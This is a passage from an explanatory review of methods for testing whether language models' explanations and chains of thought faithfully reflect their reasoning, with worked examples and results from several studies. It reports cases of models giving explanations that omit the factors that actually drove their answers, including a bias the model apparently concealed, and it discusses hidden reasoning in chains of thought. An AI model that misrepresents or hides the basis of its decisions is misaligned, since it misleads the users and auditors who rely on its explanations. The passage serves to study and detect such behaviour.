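Free-text explanations are harder to test because they don't mark particular words. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted words into the input until the model's answer changed, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted words. If it didn't, they counted it as unfaithful.

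In one e-SNLI example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit and the second reads "A tall person in a suit." The model answered that neither followed from the other. When the researchers added "blue" before "suit" in the second sentence, the model changed its answer to "contradiction". Its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which does not mention "blue", the word that changed the answer.

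The researchers tested four systems that they had built from T5, a small language model, and trained on human explanations. For each input, a trained editor tried four candidate insertions at each of four positions, and a second search did the same with random adjectives and adverbs. For one system on e-SNLI, at least one insertion changed the answer on 67.3% of inputs. The explanation omitted the insertion in 55.0% of those cases, or 37.0% of all inputs. This share of all inputs reached 51.9% and 59.0% on two commonsense datasets.

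These percentages depend on how extensively the researchers searched, as the paper acknowledges. Trying more positions and candidates would probably have revealed failures for more inputs. The figures therefore show how easily someone can provoke an unfaithful explanation, but they don't estimate how often users will meet one.

A second test in the same paper applies the idea of sufficiency to free text by building a new input from the explanation. One task asks which of two sentences defies common sense. Given "He visited a doctor to cure his sickness" and "He went to a lawyer to cure his sickness", a model correctly picked the second and explained, "Lawyers do not treat people." The researchers then replaced the sensible sentence with this explanation, and the model picked the explanation as the sentence that defied common sense. By this test, between 22.7% and 40.3% of explanations on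 this task were unfaithful, depending on the system. The test relies on handwritten rules for turning explanations into inputs, and the researchers couldn't devise any for their third dataset.

### When an explanation mentions everything

An explanation that repeats the whole input would always include the inserted word, so it would pass the insertion test without showing which words mattered. Naming or redacting every word would likewise defeat the word-list and redaction checks of Madsen and colleagues, since neither limits how many words a model may choose, although they didn't see any model redact a whole paragraph.

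To prevent this, Siegel and colleagues also count mentions of insertions that made little difference. Their correlational counterfactual test measures how far each insertion moved the model's probabilities. If P and Q are the probabilities of the possible answers before and after the insertion, the total variation distance is

TVD = ½ × sum over answers of |P(answer) − Q(answer)|

Suppose the lender's model gives approval a probability of 0.70 and rejection 0.30, and an added word changes these to 0.20 and 0.80. The distance between the two distributions is ½ × (0.50 + 0.50) = 0.50. This measure captures shifts that don't change the top answer. Checking only whether the top answer changed would miss a rise in the probability of approval from 1% to 49% but detect a rise from 49% to 51%.

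The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. It is positive if explanations mention influential words more often than irrelevant ones. Repeating the input gains nothing, because the mentions no longer vary with the effect. For Llama 2 70B, explaining its answers afterwards, the two tests gave very different pictures:

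| Dataset | Explanations that omitted an influential word | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.41 |
| ECQA (commonsense questions) | 24.1% | 0.08 |
| ComVE (which sentence defies common sense) | 70.0% | 0.17 |

The ECQA explanations look best if we only count omissions. They were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words, whether or not the words had any effect.

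Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, then ran the tests on 75 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A simpler version that records only whether the answer changed accounted for 92% of the variation in the original scores. The test therefore doesn't need probabilities, so it can be used on commercial models.

The study also found a flaw in the correlation, which is that it favours short explanations when influential insertions are rare. They usually are. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B. Suppose a model writes in two styles, and that in both it mentions influential words 45 percentage points more often than other words:

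| | Terse style | Wordy style |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of influential words | 50% | 90% |
| Mentions of other words | 5% | 45% |
| Correlation if 2% of insertions are influential | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Correlation if 50% are influential | 0.50 | 0.48 |

When few of the inserted words are influential, the wordy style's mentions of irrelevant words outnumber its useful mentions. The researchers choose the insertions, so we can learn little about the model from the balance between influential and irrelevant words. Siegel and colleagues therefore ask each model for explanations of five different lengths. They plot the two mention rates for each length and call the area under the resulting curve F-AUROC. It ranges from 0.5, when mentions carry no information, to 1. Each style in the table would score 0.725 by itself, whatever the balance. A model that could write in either style on request would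 score 0.815.

Within each model family, larger models scored higher, and more accurate models scored higher on every measure. Siegel and colleagues caution that they used ordinary commonsense tasks, on which an accurate model can explain its decisions truthfully and still sound plausible. The trend may not hold when a model relies on something its users would object to.

### Editing whole concepts

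Real explanations rarely turn on a stray adjective. They cite an applicant's income or a patient's symptoms, and the input may express either in several words or sentences. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, therefore edit concepts. A helper model, GPT-4o, does most of the work:

1. It lists the concepts in a question and possible values for each.
2. It rewrites the question to remove or replace one concept, leaving the rest alone.
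3. The model under test answers the original and each rewritten question 50 times, with explanations.
4. The helper reads the explanations and records which concepts they present as influences on the answer.

A concept's causal effect is the average, over the edits to that concept, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

Effect = sum over answers of P_edited × log(P_edited / P_original)

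The effect is zero if the edit doesn't change the answers. If the edit shifts two answers from an even split to about 88% and 12%, the effect is 0.32, using natural logarithms.

A concept's citation rate is the share of explanations that present it as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between effects and citation rates across a question's concepts. Most questions contain only a few concepts, so Matton and colleagues estimate the scores with a statistical model that pools information across questions, on the assumption that similar concepts, such as two kinds of demographic detail, have effects of similar size.

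They applied the method to 30 medical exam questions that describe a patient. One patient is a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. She is alert and oriented at the hospital, denies being underweight and refuses food and intravenous fluid. The model has to choose the best long-term treatment. These are three of the concepts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Concept removed | Effect on the answer | Citation rate |
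|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

The patient's mental status affected the recommendation more than any other concept, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned the vital signs and the refusal of treatment, which had much less effect. A doctor who read these explanations would misunderstand what the recommendation depended on.

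The evidence for this case isn't conclusive. The correlation was −0.27, with a 90% credible interval from −0.75 to 0.22, so it could plausibly be positive. The sentence that reports the patient's mental status also notes that she is anorexic. If the helper removed that detail too, the estimated effect of mental status would be too large. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the helper sometimes made mistakes.

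Across all 30 medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 0.30. On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, they scored 0.75, 0.56 and 0.62. The oldest model scored highest on both sets, contrary to the trend with size that Siegel and colleagues found. The intervals overlap heavily, so the order may be due to chance. Unlike the commonsense tasks, the bias questions also give models an incentive to hide their reasons.

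One of these questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that it couldn't tell, and explained that the situation was ambiguous. When Matton and colleagues removed the mentions of the men's wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help with measurements, although the question was no less ambiguous. Wealth had an effect of 0.64 and a citation rate of zero. They suggest that safety training had taught the model to avoid judging people when their social identity is mentioned, and that its explanations concealed this.

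This example also shows why the individual effects are worth reading alongside the correlation. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the question because it usually cited what the men were doing, which had the largest effect on its answer. But the men's wealth had an effect of 0.28, and the model cited it only 2% of the time. A model can therefore score fairly high while leaving out the very influence an auditor is looking for. The correlation can also be uninformative when no concept matters much. In the cheerleader's case, the three concepts had effects of only 0.02 to 0.04 on GPT-4o, so small errors could easily reorder them.

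### Interacting parts and unnatural text

Most of these tests change one thing at a time, which can mislead when parts of the input interact. If a review calls a film "wonderful" and "moving", the model may still answer "positive" after either word is removed, because the other is enough. An explanation that cites "wonderful" then gets no credit, even if the word contributed to the answer. Here the linearity assumption described earlier fails. The same problem arises with concepts, since removing an applicant's postcode does little to hide where she lives if the application also names her street. Matton and colleagues say their method can fail on correlated concepts, and suggest editing several together.

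An inserted word can also change how the model reads the rest of the text. Siegel and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 72B a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and asked whether the man was outdoors. The model gave "can't tell" a probability of 99.8%. When they described the building as "greyish", it gave "yes" a probability of 93.8%, explaining that sweeping the ground implied being outdoors. They call this explanation unfaithful because it doesn't indicate that "greyish" affected the answer. The explanation is incomplete, but what it says may still be true, because the added word may have made the model give more weight to the sweeping. Atanasova and colleagues recognise this possibility and assume, without testing it, that it is rare.

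Edited text can also sound unnatural. Random insertions produced a "semi-formal drummer" and the claim that nobody "ardently hates paying taxes". In their 2024 paper, Siegel and colleagues used a language model to keep only the most natural 20% of insertions. Many of these still read badly, so in the later study they kept only the top 5%.

Masking has similar side effects. In the study by Fayyaz and colleagues, masking random words changed 12.2% of Mistral's answers on a fact-checking task before further training, but masking every word changed only 1.7%. If missing information were the only cause, masking every word should have changed at least as many answers, so some of the changes probably came from how the model handled partly masked text.

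Models may also refuse to answer when words are missing. Huang and colleagues told ChatGPT to make its best guess, which yields an answer but may hide that the model no longer has any basis for one. Madsen and colleagues let the model answer "unknown" and discarded refusals to explain. Their solution is better, as long as researchers report how many cases they discard. Otherwise, a model that refuses most of the hard cases could look more faithful than it is.

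### When the answer survives the edit

When an answer stays the same after the supposedly crucial words are removed, the result is hard to interpret. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that such results make erasure tests unreliable for language models, which may answer from knowledge stored during training instead of from the input. They also say that an unchanged answer can be evidence against the explanation. Either interpretation can be right, depending on why the answer did not change.

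Fayyaz and colleagues found that, before further training, masking the entire input changed fewer than 2% of Mistral's and Llama 2's answers on e-SNLI and the fact-checking task. They attribute this to a bias towards certain answers rather than stored knowledge. Llama 2, for example, chose "entailment" for more than 80% of the e-SNLI pairs regardless of their content. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite this study, among others, for the claim that models can still predict a sentiment when no sentiment words remain, but the study did not test a sentiment task.

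In such cases the test can't be used to compare explanations. On e-SNLI, Fayyaz and colleagues tried several ways of choosing which words to mask, but none changed more than about 2% of either model's answers, so every explanation scored close to zero. Some of Mistral's scores on the fact-checking task were higher, but they are no more useful for comparing explanations, because masking random words changed more answers than masking everything. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that such biases may be why earlier studies found that faithfulness varied so much between models and tasks. Masking the whole input before running the test reveals the problem. An explanation that attributes the answer to a particular word is still wrong, but its low score doesn't show that it is worse than another explanation.

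If editing the input that an explanation cites leaves the answer unchanged, this counts against the explanation when other edits do change the answer. Suppose the lender's model rejects an applicant and the explanation cites her income, but the model rejects her again with a much higher income and approves her with a different postcode. The approval shows that the test can detect inputs that affect the decision, so the second rejection is evidence against the explanation. However, if the explanation was that the model already knew the answer and didn't need the passage, an unchanged answer after the passage is removed supports it.

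Deletion is harder to interpret when the input states a fact that the model also learned in training. Suppose a passage states that Paris is the capital of France, and the model cites the passage when it answers "Paris". Deleting the sentence won't change the answer, but this shows only that the sentence wasn't necessary. The model may still have used it the first time. Replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" in the passage is more informative. If the model now answers "Lyon", it used the passage, and the citation was accurate. If it still answers "Paris", the passage probably had little influence, although the model may have processed the false statement and overridden it.

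## Altering the chain of thought or the knowledge behind it

A model reads its chain of thought before it answers, so researchers can edit the chain just as they edit the input. These tests measure contextual faithfulness because they change the text but not the model. Other tests measure parametric faithfulness by removing from the model's weights the knowledge that a reasoning step uses.

### Four ways to alter a chain

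Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) devised four tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, each meant to rule out one way a chain of thought could misrepresent the model's reasoning. They ran the tests on a 175-billion-parameter model answering multiple-choice questions. Its chains were short, averaging four sentences.

The early answering test cuts the chain of thought short and makes the model answer after reading none of it, then the first sentence, then the first two, and so on. If the model gives its final answer from the start, the chain made no difference to the answer, and there is little reason to expect it to describe what did. Lanham and colleagues call this post-hoc reasoning, although the chain comes before the answer and a post-hoc explanation comes after it. A chain does well on this test if the answer keeps changing until late in the text.

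Adding mistakes to the chain of thought tests for the same failure. A second model rewrites one sentence to contain an error, and the first model continues the chain from there and answers. If the answer changes, the chain counts as faithful because the change shows that the model was using the text. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the second model changed 24% to 20%, the first model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

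In the paraphrasing test, a language model that isn't shown the question rewords the beginning of the chain, and the original model writes the rest. This time an unchanged result counts as faithful. If rewording made the model less accurate, the original wording might have carried information that readers would not notice, like the hidden code that Siegel and colleagues describe.

The filler-token test replaces the whole chain with dots. A longer text gives the model more computation before it has to answer, which it might use for reasoning that it never writes down. If dots improved accuracy as much as words do, the model might not be using the words at all. Lanham and colleagues therefore took a lack of improvement from dots as evidence that the chain was faithful. Later researchers make the same edit but check whether the answer changes. If it does, they count the chain as faithful, because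 the change shows that the answer depended on the words.

### Calculating the scores

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, give formulas for two of the tests. The filler-token score is a simple share:

Filler-token score = questions whose answer changes when dots replace the chain / all questions

For early answering, take a chain of N sentences. Let c(k) be 1 if the model's answer after the first k sentences matches its answer after the whole chain, and 0 otherwise. The score for that chain is

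Early-answering score = 1 − (area under c from k = 0 to k = N) / N

and the overall score is the average over all questions. Suppose the lender's model writes five sentences and then rejects an application:

| Sentences shown | Last sentence shown | Answer | c(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Approve | 0 |
| 1 | "She earns 900 a month." | Approve | 0 |
| 2 | "The repayments would be 400." | Approve | 0 |
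| 3 | "That leaves her 500." | Approve | 0 |
| 4 | "Her rent is 600." | Reject | 1 |
| 5 | "So she can't afford the loan." | Reject | 1 |

If we join the values of c with straight lines, the area under them is 0 up to the third sentence, 0.5 between the third and fourth, and 1 between the fourth and fifth. The total is 1.5, so the score is 1 − 1.5/5 = 0.7. Averaging the six values instead would give 1 − 2/6 ≈ 0.67. The formula doesn't specify which method to use, so scores from different papers may not be exactly comparable. The last value of c is always 1, so the maximum score also depends on chain length. With straight lines, it is 0.9 for a five-sentence chain and 0.75 for a two-sentence chain.

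A model that had decided on rejection because of the postcode before writing anything would score 0. But if the postcode had led the model to write these five sentences, the score would still be 0.7.

Both scores measure only whether an answer changes. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a finer version that measures how much an edit lowers the probability of the original answer.

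### What the tests found in 2023

Lanham and colleagues found that the model depended on its chain far more for some tasks than for others. In this table, higher scores mean that cutting the chain or adding a mistake changed the answer more:

| Task | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | Early answering | Adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
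| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

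The chain changed the model's answer on more than 60% of the algebra questions but on fewer than 10% of the science questions. The accuracy gained from using a chain is not a good substitute for these tests. Answers depended on the chain more for the logic questions than for any other task except algebra, yet accuracy on the logic questions rose by only one point. The chain evidently changed many of those answers without making them right much more often.

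Mistakes had more effect than cuts on every task, probably because a cut only withholds information, which the model may already have, while a mistake points it towards a different answer.

The other two tests showed no sign of hidden reasoning. Dots didn't improve accuracy on any task and slightly reduced it on some. Rewording the chain left accuracy nearly unchanged on almost all tasks.

Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes. To save computation, they measured only how often the answer with a chain of thought differed from the answer without one. A model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight tasks. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from writing a chain, so they may have been unable to use one. On addition problems, answers changed less often with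 larger models and easier problems. Lanham and colleagues concluded that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

### Results for newer models

Wang and colleagues ran the tests on three newer open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one of them a reasoning model, R1-Distill. They also tried replacing each chain with a counterfactual one, in which another model reasoned towards a different answer. These are the results for two of their four datasets, before any further training:

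| Task and model | Accuracy | Filler tokens | Early answering | Answers changed by counterfactual chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy, Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 0.042 | 0.029 | 96.2% |
| ARC Easy, Qwen3 8B | 96.4% | 0.542 | 0.021 | 88.6% |
| ARC Easy, R1-Distill 7B | 85.6% | 0.558 | 0.101 | 79.8% |
| LogiQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 0.396 | 0.299 | 94.6% |
| LogiQA, Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 0.370 | 0.303 | 96.0% |
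| LogiQA, R1-Distill 7B | 26.0% | 0.698 | 0.572 | 98.0% |

The early-answering scores of Llama and Qwen are close to those of the 2023 model, which scored 0.02 on ARC Easy and 0.26 on LogiQA. The contrast between easy science questions and logic puzzles therefore also appears in much smaller and newer models. These results provide little evidence about the largest current models.

Qwen's filler-token score on ARC Easy looks like an artefact. Cutting its chain short almost never changed its answer, but filler dots changed 54% of its answers. Since 96.4% of its original answers were correct, at least half of its answers with the dots must have been wrong. The dots probably confused it, though a single real sentence may have been enough to lead it to the right answer. Lanham and colleagues suggest a similar cause for the small losses of accuracy in their own test, because models rarely see such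 text in training.

R1-Distill has the highest filler-token and early-answering scores in the table on LogiQA, where its 26% accuracy is about what guessing would achieve. A model that is guessing will change its answer after almost any edit. The models' outputs were also partly random, so some answers would have changed without an edit. Asking for an answer twice from the same unedited chain would show how often this happens.

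### Why an answer may not change

A model can use its chain of thought even when altering the chain leaves its answer unchanged. On ARC Easy, replacing Llama's chain with dots changed only 4% of its answers, but replacing it with a chain that argued for a different answer changed 96%. Llama used the text, though it may only have copied the conclusion, but didn't need it to reach its usual answer.

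When researchers add a mistake to the chain, the model may also notice and correct it. In the television problem, it could have noticed that the figure in the question was 24%, not 20%, and calculated 7.2%. The test would then count the chain as unfaithful, although the model had read it closely enough to find the mistake. Researchers can check for this by reading how the chain continues. They also need to check that the edit actually introduced a mistake. Lanham and colleagues estimate that at least 80% of their edits introduced a plausible one, so up to a fifth may not have.

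Multiple-choice options can also hide an effect. After reaching 6%, the model chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer. If it had chosen 7.2%, the test would have recorded no change, even though the model had followed the mistaken figure exactly.

An answer can also change because the model defers to a false statement in the text when it would normally rely on its own knowledge. The change then shows how the model responds to that statement, but not how it reached its original answer.

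*Reasoning Theater* (2026) examines when a model settles on its answer. It applies early answering to two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, by interrupting the chain of thought and forcing the model to name an option. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads a partial chain and infers which option the first model will choose, without solving the question itself. If the forced answer stops changing long before Gemini can infer it, the first model probably settled on that answer earlier than its text suggests.

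### Easy questions and the accuracy problem

A model may also score low because the questions are too easy to need a chain. In the 2023 study, the model answered 96% of the ARC Easy questions correctly with a chain and 96% without one. The two answers to a question can differ only if at least one of them is wrong, so at most 4% + 4% = 8% of the answers could have changed. The score would have been low even if the model had used every word of its chain.

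Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, studied this problem in three families of open models. They used the simple measure from the comparison of model sizes, where a high rate counts as unfaithful:

Same-answer rate = questions with the same answer with and without a chain / all questions

In the Llama 2 family, the rate rose with size, as Lanham and colleagues would have predicted. In the Pythia family, the smallest models had high rates too, but mostly because they favoured certain letters whatever the question. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the answer options, asking again without a chain, and counting how often the model chose the same letter:

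Normalised rate = same-answer rate / same-letter rate after shuffling

The smallest models' rates fell sharply. Across all the models and tasks, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the normalised rate (R² = 0.74), but only 2.5% of the variation in the original rate (R² = 0.025). Bentham and colleagues warn against using the rate to measure faithfulness, since getting better at a task doesn't in itself make a model's reasoning less faithful.

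The correction may have produced part of this correlation. Suppose two models both have a same-answer rate of 90% on questions with four options. Without a chain, the first always picks A, so its same-letter rate is 100% and its normalised rate is 0.9. The second always picks the right answer, which keeps its letter in only a quarter of random shuffles. Its same-letter rate is therefore 25% and its normalised rate is 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6, which makes it look four times as unfaithful as the first.

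The R² of 0.74 is therefore a poor estimate of how much accuracy distorts the original measure. The warning still holds, because an accurate model has few answers that could change, whichever formula the researchers use. A fairer comparison would use questions that the models can't answer without a chain.

Bentham and colleagues also suggest that capable models may hold the facts from their chains of thought in their weights and use them without writing them down. If so, a chain could accurately state what the model relied on even though deleting it would not change the answer.

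### Unlearning a reasoning step

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, make a similar objection to tests that edit the text. They argue that the model may be able to reconstruct a deleted fact, but they don't measure how often this happens. Their own test changes the model:

1. The model writes a chain and answers the question, and a program splits the chain into sentences.
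2. The researchers pick one sentence and train the model to be less likely to produce it. They change only the weights that are thought to store facts, and target only content words, so that the model doesn't forget how to reason in writing.
3. The altered model answers the question directly, without a chain.
4. The researchers go back to the original model and repeat the procedure with the next sentence.

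Suppose a model says that a magnet won't pick up a copper coin, and its chain of thought includes "Copper isn't magnetic." If the model unlearns this sentence and then says that the magnet will pick up the coin, it was probably using that fact.

Tutek and colleagues give each chain a binary score. Sun and colleagues later proposed a proportional one:

Binary score = 1 if unlearning at least one step changes the answer, 0 otherwise

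Proportional score = steps whose unlearning changes the answer / all steps

If a chain has five steps and unlearning either of two of them changes the answer, the binary score is 1 and the proportional score is 0.4. The binary score tends to be higher for long chains, since each extra step is another one that could change the answer. Including a harmless aside lowers a chain's proportional score.

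Tutek and colleagues also measure how much unlearning each step lowers the probability of the original answer, to find out which steps matter most. If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.30, the step scores 0.50. They describe the score as ranging from 0 to 1, but one step in their own example has a negative score because unlearning it made the original answer more likely.

Unlearning lowered the probability of the targeted sentence by 19% to 72% on average, depending on the model and dataset. Tutek and colleagues also checked whether it damaged the whole model, which would have undermined the test. The altered models gave the same answers as before to at least 94.8% of other questions from the same dataset, and their scores on a general exam hardly changed.

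Across four small models and four datasets, 22% to 71% of chains passed the binary test. Tutek and colleagues also added mistakes to the same models' chains, which changed 16% to 65% of answers. Unlearning gave the higher figure in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and they conclude that tests on the chain's text may underestimate faithfulness.

The tests that alter the model's knowledge include only questions that the model answers the same way with and without its chain of thought, because if the answers differed, it might be reasoning differently in the two cases. The same-answer rate would count all of these chains as unfaithful. Both results can be right, because the model may need to know a fact without needing to write it down.

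### What unlearning can and can't show

A pass is weaker evidence than it appears, because some steps state the answer itself. One chain that Tutek and colleagues analyse contains such a step, and unlearning it made the model less likely to give that answer. Training a model not to write "the magnet won't pick up the coin" could change its answer whatever its reasons were. Since the binary score needs only one successful step, a chain might pass because of its conclusion alone.

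Unlearning could also damage related knowledge that the chain doesn't mention. Tutek and colleagues found that answers changed more often when unlearning was more thorough, with a correlation of 0.935. They take this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful, but heavier training might also damage more of what the model knows about copper and magnets. The other questions they used as a check would reveal this damage only if they concerned the same subject. A stricter check would be to unlearn a related fact that the chain doesn't state.

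There is some evidence that unlearning changes more than the model's answer. Tutek and colleagues looked at cases where unlearning had changed the answer both with and without a chain of thought. According to a language-model judge, the model's new chain supported a different answer than the old chain did in 67% to 94% of these cases.

When the answer stays the same after unlearning, Tutek and colleagues note that the unlearning may have failed, the model may have had another valid route to the answer, or the chain may be unfaithful. They therefore treat the share of chains that pass as a lower limit on the share that are faithful, assuming the passes are genuine. A model's results on this test can also differ from its results on tests that alter the chain's text. In Zaman and Srivastava's study of hinted questions, Google's gemma-3-4b-it did relatively well when dots replaced its chains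 and relatively badly under unlearning.

Sun and colleagues point out the most important limit for an auditor: researchers can unlearn only the knowledge that the chain states. If the lender's model writes "an income of 900 is too low", they can test whether it uses this belief about incomes, but the procedure would not lead them to the postcode. The method is also better suited to questions about facts, which Tutek and colleagues chose because a model can unlearn a fact more easily than it can unlearn how to do arithmetic.

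### Tracing information from the prompt to the answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, look for hidden influences without having to guess what they are. They ask whether information from the prompt P reaches the answer A through the chain C, or takes a shortcut past it. They set three requirements for a faithful chain:

- **Sufficiency:** The chain is enough to determine the answer. In symbols, H(A | C) is low, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.
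- **Completeness:** Once we know the chain, the prompt tells us almost nothing more about the answer. In symbols, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I is the information that the prompt adds.
- **Necessity:** The answer depends causally on the chain, so changing the chain changes the answer.

Jia and colleagues call the three properties logically independent, but perfect sufficiency guarantees completeness. The prompt can't remove more uncertainty than the chain has left:

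I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C) ≤ H(A | C)

This matters because a chain often states its conclusion. If the lender's model writes "Income is too low, so reject" and always follows that conclusion, the chain leaves no uncertainty about the decision. The chain is therefore sufficient and complete, even if the postcode led the model to write it. The completeness requirement can detect a hint that changes the answer without changing the reasoning, but it can miss an influence that changes both.

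To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues have a separate reference model read the chain and calculate its uncertainty about the answer. For the other two properties, they use attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text while producing the next word. They block the answer's access to either the prompt or the chain and measure how far its probabilities move, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL):

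Shortcut = KL(normal answer probabilities ‖ probabilities with the prompt blocked)

Necessity = KL(normal answer probabilities ‖ probabilities with the chain blocked)

Suppose the lender's model normally gives rejection a probability of 0.90. Blocking the application lowers this to 0.50, while blocking the chain lowers it only to 0.85. The shortcut measure is then about 0.37 and the necessity measure about 0.01, which suggests that the decision depends mostly on the application and very little on the chain.

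Blocking access to the prompt can still leave a model with more than the words of the chain. The model computed its internal representation of those words while it could see the prompt, and Wang and colleagues note that this representation can retain information about the question. The model might therefore still use the postcode in its answer when the application is blocked, although no reader could find the postcode in the chain.

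Wang and colleagues use the same kind of block to make models depend more on their chains. For Llama 3.1 8B on ARC Easy, blocking the question raised the filler-token score from 0.042 to 0.610 without training. The block forces the model to depend on the chain but doesn't make the chain more informative. Once dots have replaced the chain, a model without access to the question has only the answer options to work from, so its answer is bound to change often.

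Jia and colleagues also use gradients, which show how strongly the answer would respond to a tiny change in each token, the unit of text that a model processes. If g is this sensitivity, then

Prompt share = sum of g over the prompt / sum of g over the prompt, chain and answer

Chain share = sum of g over the chain / sum of g over the prompt, chain and answer

If the sums are 3 for the prompt, 6 for the chain and 1 for the answer, the prompt share is 0.3 and the chain share is 0.6. A high chain share suggests that the model uses its reasoning, while a high prompt share suggests that it takes a shortcut. Because the shares are calculated from sums, a long chain can get a larger share just by containing more tokens. Gradients also describe only the effects of tiny changes, so they may not predict the effect of deleting a sentence.

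Jia and colleagues prefer gradients to blocking, partly because the shortcut measure becomes unreliable when a model is almost certain of its answer. But calculating gradients requires access to the model's weights, which the lender's auditor wouldn't have if the lender used a commercial model through an online service.

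## Checking consistency across runs, wordings and input attributions

An auditor who can't see a model's weights can send it the same loan application twice, or reword the request, and check whether its answers and explanations stay consistent. Another check, CC-SHAP, compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation.

### Running the same prompt again

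Language models usually choose each word partly at random. Setting a parameter called temperature to 0 makes a model pick the most probable word every time, but its outputs can still vary between runs. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites studies in which hosted models responded differently to repeated requests under settings that should have been deterministic.

This variation can look like the effect of an edit. If a model rejects an application with probability p, two independent runs will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 32% for p = 0.8. If the auditor runs the application once, changes the postcode and runs it again, she would see a different decision about a third of the time even if the postcode had no effect. This is why Herrewijnen and colleagues object to relying on a single run. The auditor could instead run each version 20 times. If the model rejects the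 original 16 times and the edited version 5 times, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Published scores don't always include this correction. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested eight configurations of Claude, GPT and Gemini models at temperature 0. The models recommended financial advisers for 100 synthetic clients, rated the risk of 100 synthetic prompts, and named the three features that most influenced each answer. To calculate a feature's necessity score, the researchers changed that feature, ran the model three times, and counted how often the answer differed from the original. The formula doesn't subtract the rate at which answers change without an edit, so a feature with no influence can score above zero.

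Explanations are harder to compare than answers because a model can reword or reorder the same reasons. Pawar and colleagues had models cite three features, asked again, and measured the share of the three positions where the text changed. When models named features in their own words, 92.9% of positions changed for the adviser task and 85.8% for the risk task. When models had to choose from a fixed list of names, the figures fell to 23.5% and 24.0%. Some of the drop occurred because a fixed list prevents paraphrases, such as "income" and "annual earnings", which the measure counts as changes. The measure also counts changes of order, so a model that swaps its first two features has changed two of the three positions while naming the same features.

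Open-ended text seems to vary most between runs. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered 44 questions about a research paper eight times, starting afresh each time. The average similarity between runs was 0.664 out of 1, but it reached 0.921 for factual questions, such as the one asking for the paper's reference. The study didn't test self-explanations, but most of them are open-ended too.

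### Rewording the prompt

The auditor can also reword "Should we approve this loan?" as "Is this a loan we should approve?" Herrewijnen and colleagues treat sensitivity to wording as a separate source of variation, because models can react to spacing, capital letters and punctuation. They also cite evidence that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate, so the decision the model explains may differ from the one it would have made without the request.

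Tests that edit the input are harder to interpret when the model is sensitive to wording. Deleting "lives in 4417" removes a fact, but it also changes the wording. Changing the phrase to "resides in 4417" would show how much the model reacts to wording alone.

Pawar and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on the risk task. The risk score changed about 31% of the time when they replaced the risky passage that a model had cited first with another from the same risk category, and about 71% of the time when the replacement came from a contrasting category. A large part of the apparent effect therefore occurs even when the category stays the same. Some of the 31% may reflect differences in how dangerous the two passages are, rather than in how they are worded. The figure also includes changes of a single point on a five-point scale.

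Rewording a prompt may move the point at which a model changes its answer. An explanation such as "An income of 2,000 would have changed my answer" could then be true under one wording and false under another. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) examined this possibility with 50 versions of a prompt that asked Llama 3.3 70B to predict people's incomes and 20 versions of the request for an explanation. Its results at a temperature of 1.0 differed little overall from the main results, although individual cases may still have changed.

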